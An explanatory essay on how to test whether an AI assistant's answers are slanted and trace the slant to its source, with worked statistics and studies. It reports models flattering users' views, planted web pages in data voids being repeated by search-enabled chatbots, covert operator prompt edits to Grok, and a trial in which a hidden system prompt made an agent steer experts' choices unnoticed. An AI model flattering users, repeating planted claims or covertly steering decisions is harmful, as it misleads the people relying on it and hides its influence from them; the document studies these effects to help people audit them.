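These results don't rank the companies, because the researchers developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude, which makes Claude more likely to look bad. In another task, models had to choose between two leisure activities at random. GPT-5.5 did poorly, tending to choose activities it had rated highly in separate sessions, with a correlation of 0.82. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such tendency at their highest reasoning setting.

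### More wordings or more repetitions

A critic reanalysed the study's released data and objected that three wordings were too few. For Claude Opus 4.8, the AI Bubble gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was about five times as large in one wording as in another. With 1,000 answers per wording, the researchers could be very sure of the gap for those three questions, but users will ask in their own words, and three wordings are a small sample of the ways they might ask.

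To test whether a gap would hold across wordings, we can treat each wording's gap as one observation. The *t* statistic is the average gap divided by its standard error. With three observations, *t* has to be above 4.30 or below −4.30 to meet the usual 5% standard. The critic's *t* was −2.29, which falls short.

The table applies the same calculation to the paper's published gaps between Anthropic and the average of the other five companies, in percentage points:

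| | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 | −2.1 |

Only the result for Opus 4.7 passes. The results for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 don't show that those models are unbiased, since a real gap is easy to miss with only three observations. The study tested six models, so if the results are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one would reach −7.3 or beyond by luck.

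One of the researchers agreed that three wordings aren't much better than one and that 20 would have been better for this purpose, but noted that the paper's abstract doesn't mention different wordings. That is a fair defence of the abstract, but someone deciding whether to trust an assistant still needs to know how it responds to wordings that nobody has tested.

We can estimate how much 20 wordings would have helped. For Opus 4.8, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points across wordings, and random variation within each wording adds a standard error of about 0.2. With three wordings of 1,000 answers each, the standard error of the average gap is √((1.9² + 0.2²) / 3), or 1.1 points. It would still be 1.1 with a million answers per wording, because more answers don't reduce the differences between wordings.

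With 20 wordings and 50 answers each, the error within each wording grows to about 0.9 points. But the overall standard error falls to √((1.9² + 0.9²) / 20), or 0.47. The threshold for *t* also falls, from 4.30 to 2.09. The margin of error on the average gap therefore shrinks from 4.7 points to about 1 point, with a third as many answers. (This is only a rough estimate, because the 1.9 itself comes from three wordings.)

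The critic also questioned the assumption that the company named in AI Bubble shouldn't matter. Gemini gave its lowest estimates when the company was Anthropic, lower than for Google. When the user named Anthropic rather than no company, Gemini's estimates shifted in the same direction as Claude's and more than half as far. Perhaps something about Anthropic makes models in general more optimistic.

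The researchers replied that, read literally, the question is about the whole industry, so the investment is irrelevant. But some models treated it as a question about the named company. According to the researchers, that reading explains all of Gemini's bias about Google but not Claude's about Anthropic. They also noted that AGI Tweet and Job Offer are less ambiguous and still show a bias towards Anthropic. These are good reasons to suspect a real preference in Claude, but we can't tell from them how much of the AI Bubble gap that preference explains.

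A tester can correct for this by subtracting another model's gap. If Claude's estimate is 6 points lower for Anthropic than for other companies, and a rival's model also rates Anthropic 4 points lower, only 2 points are specific to Claude. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected data that allow this comparison. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and published their plan in advance. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers' controversies than about other companies'. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

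The result for OpenAI differs from the one in AI Bubble, where GPT models didn't favour their maker. A model may give an even-handed forecast but still criticise its maker too lightly when discussing a scandal, so it is worth testing the kind of question one intends to ask.

Another objection was that a user in Donation Bet who mentions a good cause hints at the answer he wants, so the model may be trying to please him rather than acting on values of its own. The researchers replied that the user also asks for the most accurate estimate. In a variant where the estimate decided whether the user or his friend would choose the charity, Claude models favoured the user, but less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. This suggests that trying to please the user explains part of the effect. To separate the two explanations better, the critic proposed a version in which the user wants one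 thing and the model's supposed values favour another. The researchers agreed that this would be interesting.

### Choosing a comparison

Counterfactual prompts can show that an assistant's answers differ between versions, but not which answers are right. An assistant that says $8,000 in every version would pass the test even if that figure were slanted. To find such a slant, the officer has to compare the answers with something outside the assistant.

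It is best to compare the assistant's answer with good evidence on the same question. For the price of a heater, she could use recent quotes from installers or the council engineers' estimate. Expert opinion is useful when the evidence is hard to interpret, but she should check who chose and paid the experts. Another AI model is convenient, but it may have learned from the same campaign pages, so two models that agree on $8,000 may be no more independent than the letters and the assistant were.

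Some questions, such as whether cleaner air is worth the cost to households, have no correct answer to compare with. For these, the officer could ask the assistant for the best case for the rule and the best case against it, and compare the answers' length, tone and quality. This works well when both sides have reasonable arguments, but it would be a poor test of a factual question, where an accurate assistant should often favour one side.

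Different measures of fairness can give an AI assistant very different scores. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but only 28% for acknowledging opposing viewpoints on Anthropic's test of political bias. Someone who thinks a neutral answer should include the other side's view would judge the model much more harshly than someone who only wants both sides to get similar treatment. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) that answers to questions without a universal right answer inevitably reflect some values.

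### The politics of a neutral question

Studies of political slant often give a model a standard questionnaire and compare its answers with those of people from each party. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with six models and American survey questions. They then added a sentence about who was asking and left the questions unchanged. The table gives results for the 500 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans:

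| What the prompt said about the asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above for each model |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models lean left when a prompt doesn't describe the asker, but this doesn't predict how they will answer a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that such a prompt isn't neutral. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which answer that person wanted to hear, and 75% of the time the models chose the one Democrats prefer.

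These replies are the models' own accounts, so they are weak evidence of what caused the lean. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the conservative cue had a much bigger effect than the progressive one. Part of the reason may be that the answers were already so close to Democrats' that they had little room to move further left. Neither point changes the finding that the answers shifted a lot for a conservative asker.

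It is also unclear what result would count as neutral. A model halfway between the two American parties might be well to one side in another country. And on a question of fact, the midpoint between two parties' views can be wrong. Auditors should therefore state their comparison, for example "closer to Democrats than to Republicans", and repeat the test with different askers. If the officer tells the assistant she is worried about costs, she is no longer testing the answer a supporter of the rule would get.

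### A test for one afternoon

The officer tests whether mentioning the clean-air rule changes the price the assistant gives. She describes a house that already has suitable wiring and asks for a single dollar figure for replacing its gas water heater with an electric one this month. In one version, she first says that the council is considering a rule to end the sale of new gas heaters. In the other, she first says that the council is updating its advice to homeowners. The price of the job should be the same in both.

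She writes 12 differently worded pairs of prompts and runs each prompt five times, alternating between the two versions. That makes 120 sessions, or three hours at a minute and a half each. A colleague copies the prices into a spreadsheet without seeing the prompts. They agree beforehand to use the midpoint if the assistant gives a range, and to count refusals separately.

Suppose the average is $5,300 with the rule and $4,600 without it. In the 12 pairs, mentioning the rule changes the average price by these amounts, in dollars:

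900, 400, 1,300, 200, 1,100, 700, −100, 1,500, 600, 800, 300, 700

The price goes up in 11 of the 12 pairs. If the rule made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 11 going the same way, up or down, would be 26 in 4,096, or 0.6%. To estimate the size of the effect, she calculates the standard deviation of the 12 changes, $463, and divides it by √12 to get a standard error of $134. With 12 pairs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.20, so the interval runs from about $400 to $1,000.

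She now has good evidence that mentioning the rule raises the assistant's price for this job. But $700 is far too little to turn a typical price into $8,000. Suppose she also finds the engineers' estimate in its badly scanned file, and it gives $3,600 for a house like this. The assistant's price is $1,000 above that estimate even when nobody mentions the rule, a gap that the counterfactual test couldn't detect. She should check the estimate against a few installers' quotes before blaming the assistant, because the engineers' prices may be out of date.

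If the average change had been close to zero, with the same standard error, she could have ruled out an effect of more than about $300 on this question. She couldn't have concluded that the assistant was neutral about the rule, because it might still leave out the air-quality benefits or cite mostly the rule's opponents. She would need a different score to detect that. If she tries many scores, about one in 20 will look significant by luck, so she should choose the main one before she starts.

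Her test prompts are also shorter and tidier than her real requests. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of models' brand preferences, cautions that results from short prompts can fail to predict how models behave in realistic use. She could repeat the test with her original long request, attachments included, and change only the sentence about the rule. If the price still rises, she will know that the slant affects her work, but not whether it comes from the model's training, the operator's instructions or the pages the assistant retrieves.

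## Finding where a slant entered the assistant

The assistant's price rose by about $700 when the officer mentioned the rule, and was $1,000 above the engineers' estimate even when she didn't. The rise and the gap may have different causes. If the operator's instructions cause the rise, a call to the software company might fix it. If the gap comes from the training data, neither she nor the operator can do much about it.

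She can look for each origin by repeating the test with one stage changed and everything else the same. The stages nearest to her are the easiest to change, and she needs to start with them because she can't tell what the model learned in training while it is still reading web pages.

| Possible origin | Keep the same | Change | If the slant shrinks | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The assistant and the job | Use a new account with no saved memory, and vary the opinion she expresses | The assistant was adapting to her | Other users probably get it too |
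| Retrieved pages | The model, instructions and question | Switch search off, or supply a fixed set of pages | The pages contributed | The model can produce it without those pages |
| Paid placement | The model, question and account history | Use a version without advertising | Advertising may have contributed | Advertising is probably not the cause |
| The operator's instructions | The model, pages and question | Use the developer's model without them | The instructions contributed | The developer's other customers may get it too |
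| The developer's tuning | The question, with search off | Use the same model from before tuning | Tuning contributed | It was there before tuning |
| Training data | The question and tuning, with search off | Retrain without the suspect documents or, more cheaply, ask in another language | The documents contributed (a language difference only suggests this) | Other documents may be enough to produce it |

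If a slant remains after an investigator changes one stage, the test doesn't completely rule out that stage as a source. For example, if a figure is both in the training data and on a web page, the assistant may give it whether search is on or off.

### What the user brings

Along with the user's latest question, an assistant receives the earlier messages in the conversation and, if it has a memory feature, notes from previous conversations. Models tend to agree with the opinions in this material. Requarth describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more likely to return for more. They often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views.

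Agreement from such a model is weak evidence. Suppose a colleague and the assistant both agree with the officer 90% of the time when she is right, but when she is wrong, the colleague agrees 40% of the time and the assistant 60%. If she starts out 50% confident that she is right, the colleague's agreement should raise her confidence to 69%, but the assistant's only to 60%.

A user's opinion on one subject can also affect an assistant's answers on another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations in which users with different political identities discussed abortion and then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers about guns mirrored the identity the user had expressed on abortion. The officer could therefore leave her opinion of heaters out of a question and still get an answer that depends on something she said earlier.

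She ran her test in fresh sessions with no memory, so her history can't explain the $700. But the assistant may have treated anyone who mentioned the rule as a likely opponent of it, much as the models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested adjusted to the asker's politics. To check, she can add one version in which she says she supports the rule and another in which she says she opposes it. If the price is about the same in both, her apparent opinion is probably not the cause.

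### What the assistant finds on the web

Retrieval is most vulnerable in *data voids*, which are topics on which the web has little or no reliable material, because whoever publishes a page about one has few competitors. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) constructed 56 data voids, published one page about each, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics.

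Material from the planted pages, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers. This rose to 42% when the page was on an established website or the researchers had submitted a new site to search engines. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited the material included a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly, and the researchers found no large difference between the three systems.

There could easily be a data void around the cost of replacing a heater in the officer's city. The campaign's pages are easy for software to read, while the engineers' estimate is in a badly scanned file. So the assistant could rely on the campaign's pages even if nobody at the campaign had thought about AI.

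Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted claims vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that 5% of 416 answers collected the following month supported such claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

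Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked and counted. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, while the study with the 5% result also asked about claims that major news outlets had debunked. GDI's 70% also includes answers that repeated a claim but questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter a planted claim, because ordinary users ask about other things.

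The best way to test whether retrieved pages cause a slant is to change only the pages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about territorial disputes. When they gave models articles from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreigners.

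Removing pages is harder to interpret. GDI stopped Claude from retrieving anything from 191 sites, which cut the number of answers drawing on those sites from 30 of 34 to 1. But about as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 and 13 of 34). The claims may have reached Claude through other sites or its training, or the sample may have been too small to show a change. The officer could have the same problem if she excluded the trade association's page, because news stories that quote it would still be available. She would learn more by giving the assistant a fixed set of pages, such as the engineers' estimate and some installers' quotes.

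The assistant's citations are a good place to look for suspect pages, but the list may be incomplete. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The officer should also repeat each question, as in her first test. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes stated it as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it.

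### What advertisers pay for

An advertiser could pay to have its product promoted within a chatbot's answer. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built such a chatbot for *GenAI Advertising*. Their software inferred the user's interests from the conversation, picked one of ten relevant products at random and instructed the model to promote it. They gave each of 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

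People found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive, but 49% of the people shown labels still noticed no ads. Few clicked on the label to find out more, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. Tang and Shin (2026) report in a later article, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

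Because the software picked products at random, the researchers knew that a recommendation had nothing to do with the product's quality. A user of a commercial assistant can't know this, since a heavily advertised heater may also be a good one. The user could compare its answers with those from an ad-free version, but that version may also use a different model. A label on an advertisement beside the answer doesn't show whether the advertiser's money affected the answer. The officer's council pays for its assistant, which makes advertising less likely, and she can check whether the contract rules it out.

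### What the operator's instructions change

An operator can change an assistant's behaviour overnight by editing the system prompt. The best-documented cases involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that when users asked Grok in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation, its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but an xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had made the change and said the company had reversed it.

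In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

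Users noticed these changes because the answers were so odd, but a shift in ordinary political answers is harder to see. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the Times tested such edits by combining xAI's past prompts with the same 41 political questions. According to the result quoted by FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. An average over all the questions would have hidden part of both shifts.

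The Times also tried "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses, and got more neutral answers. The Decoder concluded that xAI had deliberately given the public version its slant. The comparison is good evidence that xAI's instructions affected the answers, but weaker evidence that xAI got the result it wanted. A third of the answers moved to the left, which xAI presumably didn't intend if it was trying to move Grok to the right.

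The officer could similarly put her questions directly to the developer's model, without the software company's instructions. If the $700 disappears, she can ask the company for its prompt and remove one line at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's instructions.

If the company refuses, the officer can still watch for changes. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to detect an altered system prompt from the answers alone. The method was tested on Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten for the test to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that it works on long, realistic prompts, though the test included only one altered prompt. If the officer repeated her questions every month, she might learn when the answers changed. A sudden change would point to the prompt, the search results or a new model, because a model's training doesn't change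 between releases.

### What the developer's tuning adds

A newly trained model, called a *base model*, mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then tune it on example conversations and, often, on pairs of better and worse answers. Whoever chooses these examples can introduce a slant. A tester has to compare the base model with the tuned one to separate this slant from the effect of the earlier training data.

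Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the source of political slant in OLMo 3, whose developer has released both the model and its data from successive stages of training. They used AI models to classify samples of the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main training data, 6.3 to 1 in the example conversations, and 4.5 to 1 in the pairs of answers.

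The base model already leaned in the same direction as the tuned versions on the eight policy issues the researchers tested, such as migration and social welfare, so these ratios alone don't show that tuning created the lean. Tuning did change how strongly the model expressed its positions. This difference is hard to interpret because base models often fail to answer the question. A tuned model may seem to have firmer opinions partly because it answers more consistently.

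Most companies don't release their base models, so outsiders compare successive releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often. An average that counts refusals as neutral hides this change. But two releases can differ in their training data as well as their tuning, and whether xAI intended the change is "not observable from the outside".

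### What the model learned from its training data

Governments can influence a model by publishing a lot of free text, without dealing with its developer. Li and colleagues looked for state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training models. Among English-language pages from state media, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase happened because independent public broadcasters blocked the software that collects pages. All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share was 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur.

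Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether training on state media affects a model's answers. They further trained copies of the open model Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. When asked in Chinese, a copy trained on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese government gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web pages, so neither the language nor the subject explains all of the effect.

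The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English. Nine people read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked that answer about half the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models asked in the local language were also more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media.

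A model might instead be adapting its answer to who it infers the user is. A question in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, who may seem more likely to support the government. The Llama experiment shows that training data can produce the pattern, and the comparison between languages shows that commercial models have it, but neither shows how much of the pattern in commercial models was caused by training data. Waight and colleagues accept that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and argue that media control best explains all their results together.

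The officer's best test for the cost of heaters in her city is to switch search off and question the developer's model directly. If the price it gives is still too high, the cause is probably in the training data or the tuning. Comparing languages won't help her much here.

### What tracing an answer to documents can prove

*Training-data attribution* is the attempt to identify the documents behind a model's answer. The simplest method is to search the training data for matching text. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, another public collection, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would have missed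 most of them.

A match shows that two documents share wording, but not that a particular model learned from either, and companies filter public collections before using them. An outsider can instead test a commercial model by giving it the beginning of a distinctive passage and seeing whether it completes the rest. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them. Because a model can guess a formulaic phrase without having seen it, the researchers also checked that these phrases were no more predictable than common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

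DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) used longer passages. When given the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data, had saved the article at least 17 times. But the archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian site whose articles DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce. Perhaps Meta had filtered them out, or the model had learned from them without memorising them.

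A model's ability to complete an article also doesn't show that the article changed the model's opinions. A model could memorise propaganda and still describe it as false when asked. The officer's case is harder because "$8,000" is too short to trace. The figure will also appear in unrelated training data, such as used car prices and dental bills, so she would need a distinctive phrase from the cost study.

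Another approach is to compare a model's opinions with those in its training data. Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two across the eight policy issues, which they call associative rather than causal. The correlation also can't identify which dataset was responsible, because opinions in the four main training datasets they studied had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's positions correlate at 0.88 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the other dataset must be at least 0.71, even if it wasn't trained on any of it.

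To prove that a document affected an answer, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changed, which is far too expensive for a large model. *Influence functions* approximate this by estimating how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more or less in training. The calculation requires access to the model's weights and training documents, which most companies keep private, and it can be inaccurate for large models.

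Even a perfect calculation could mislead someone who considered one document at a time. If 1,000 pages repeat the $8,000 figure, removing any one will change almost nothing, but removing all of them might change the answer completely. The officer would need to group all the pages that trace back to the trade association's study and test them together. If the answer changed, she would know that the study had contributed to it, but not whether the association had tried to influence an AI model.

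### Slants with several causes or no designer

Testing one stage at a time can mislead if two stages interact. Suppose the officer repeats her test with and without search, and with and without the operator's instructions. The table shows how much mentioning the rule adds to the price in each case.

| | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| With the operator's instructions | $700 | $100 |
| Without them | $150 | $50 |

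Switching search off removes $600 of the $700, and dropping the instructions removes $550. These reductions add up to more than $700 because most of the effect needs both search and the instructions. Perhaps the instructions tell the assistant to cover local objections to any policy the user mentions, and the pages it then finds belong to the campaign. The part that appears only when the two are combined is 700 − 100 − 150 + 50, or $500. The $50 that remains with both removed is added back because it is subtracted twice. The operator could fix most of the problem by changing either one.

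She needs a lot of data to be sure of this. If each figure in the table has a standard error of $134, as in her first test, the $500 has a standard error of $134 × √4, or $268. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −$40 to $1,040, so the two stages might not be interacting. Using 48 pairs of prompts for each version instead of 12 would narrow the interval to about $240 to $760, but would increase the testing time from 12 hours to 48.

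Suppose also that the price without any mention of the rule stays at about $4,600 in all four versions. Neither search nor the operator's instructions would then explain why the price is $1,000 above the engineers' estimate. The training data or the tuning might explain it, or the estimate might be too low. She can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the tuning without the base model.

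Stages also interacted when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. According to The Decoder, xAI said an outdated instruction had made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. On this account, both the instruction and the posts were needed to produce the praise. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to JNS, and xAI said the underlying model was not the cause. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's training had probably played a part too, since it included posts from X. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations are compatible, and xAI was in a much better position than outsiders to test them.

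Finding the stage where a slant entered doesn't always identify someone who wanted it. When Grok 4 came out that month, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions, although its prompt didn't tell it to. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion that Grok had inferred that Musk's opinions were relevant because he owns xAI. If he is right, someone could read the whole prompt and interview everyone who wrote it without finding a decision to favour Musk.

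## Measuring how far a belief or decision moved

Even if the officer works out exactly why the assistant's price is too high, she won't know whether it changed her advice, because people can ignore a strong slant or be swayed by a weak one when a decision is close. To find out, she needs to know what she would have written without the assistant.

### What would have happened otherwise

The *influence* of a piece of content on someone is the difference between what she believes or does after seeing it and what she would have believed or done without it. If the officer wrote $8,000 and would otherwise have written $5,000, the assistant's influence on her figure was $3,000. But she can't both use the assistant and do without it for the same piece of advice, so nobody can observe both figures.

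An adviser's earlier estimate is an imperfect substitute for the one she would have made without the AI assistant. Suppose she wrote $5,000 in her notes on Monday and $8,000 in her advice on Friday. The assistant could have caused the change, but so could the letters that arrived in between. The estimate of a colleague who never uses AI is also imperfect, because he may be more careful about costs or have easier cases.

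Researchers can't solve this problem for one person, but they can measure the average influence over a group. Imagine that we could see both figures for four officers working on the same advice:

| Officer | Figure with the assistant | Figure without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| B | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| C | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| D | $5,000 | $6,000 | −$1,000 |
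| Average | $6,750 | $5,750 | $1,000 |

In reality, we would see only one of the two figures for each officer. Suppose we draw lots to decide which two get the assistant. If A and B get it, we see an average of $8,000 with the assistant and $5,000 without it, a gap of $3,000. If C and D get it, the gap is −$1,000. Neither gap matches the true average influence of $1,000, but the average gap over the six possible draws is exactly that. With hundreds of officers, a single draw would usually come close.

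Drawing lots works because careful and careless officers have the same chance of getting the assistant. If they chose for themselves, the careless ones might all choose it, and adding more officers wouldn't correct the resulting error.

Influence also depends on what else people have read. Suppose these are the shares of officers who would write $8,000:

| | Saw the letters | Didn't see the letters |
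|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 80% | 70% |
| Didn't use it | 75% | 5% |

The officer in the invented case had both the letters and the assistant, which together add 75 percentage points. The assistant adds 65 points for officers who haven't seen the letters, but only 5 for those who have. If researchers showed everybody the letters, they would miss the larger effect and could conclude that the assistant hardly matters.

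### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this assumption. The researchers did the work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agent was Anthropic's own Claude Code.

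Fifty analysts experienced in working out causes and effects from data spent about an hour on a task for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had offered its members an advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four decisions before estimating the gain:

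| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much farms changed after some enrolled | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

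An expert could defend either option for each choice. But each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin toss for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth toss did the same for the final recommendation. A hidden system prompt told the agent which side to take, and also told it to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

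In the study described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), researchers calculated the effect by taking the share of analysts who chose an option when their agent favoured it and subtracting the share who chose it when their agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points on the four analytical decisions. Analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence.

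Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Switching was 53 percentage points less common when the agent agreed, so only about 7% would have changed their minds anyway.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The other 85% weren't necessarily hiding something, because analysts asked to justify a method normally give a technical reason and might not mention a human colleague who suggested it either. But anyone relying on these explanations to learn what influenced the analysis would have missed most of the agent's part in it.

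The result for the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's side made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Each analyst made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions, so the trial measured this effect less precisely.

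The 17 points also leave out any influence the agent had through the four earlier decisions. Each analyst wrote her recommendation after seeing an estimate that depended on those decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service from only the coin tosses for the first four decisions. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore have a large effect on a policy without recommending it.

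Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. These percentages correspond to six of 11 analyses and three of 50. According to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or experience. Even if the agent did prevent most of the errors, it also strongly influenced the analysts' choices. A manager who checked only for mistakes would see a clear improvement but would not see that a coin toss had determined the method.

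The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years of experience in analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. The late registration hardly matters for a 72-point effect, but it is another reason to be cautious about the recommendation.

It is also unclear how many analysts changed their beliefs. Some may have found the agent's argument convincing, while others may have let the agent carry on without being convinced. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell these cases apart.

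### From a group to one person

Suppose one of the analysts had an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and she chose yield per hectare. She might have chosen it anyway. The trial can't show whether she would have, but it puts bounds on the probability that the side her agent favoured changed her choice.

To keep the calculation simple, assume the choices split 86 to 14 in both directions. That is, 86% choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14% do when it favours yield per dollar. There are four possible kinds of analyst:

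| Kind of analyst | Agent favours hectares | Agent favours dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses hectares | Hectares | Hectares |
| Always chooses dollars | Dollars | Dollars |
| Follows the agent | Hectares | Dollars |
| Does the opposite | Dollars | Hectares |

If nobody does the opposite of what the agent advises, the 14% who choose hectares against its advice must be people who always choose hectares. The 86% who choose hectares when the agent favours it are that 14% plus the 72% who follow the agent. So for an analyst who went along with her agent, the chance that its advice determined her choice is 72/86, or about 84%.

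If some analysts do the opposite, the chance is higher. If 4% do, only 10% always choose hectares, because the 14% includes that 4%. The followers must then be 76%, and the chance is 76/86, or 88%. The 84% is therefore a minimum. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this chance the *probability of necessity*.

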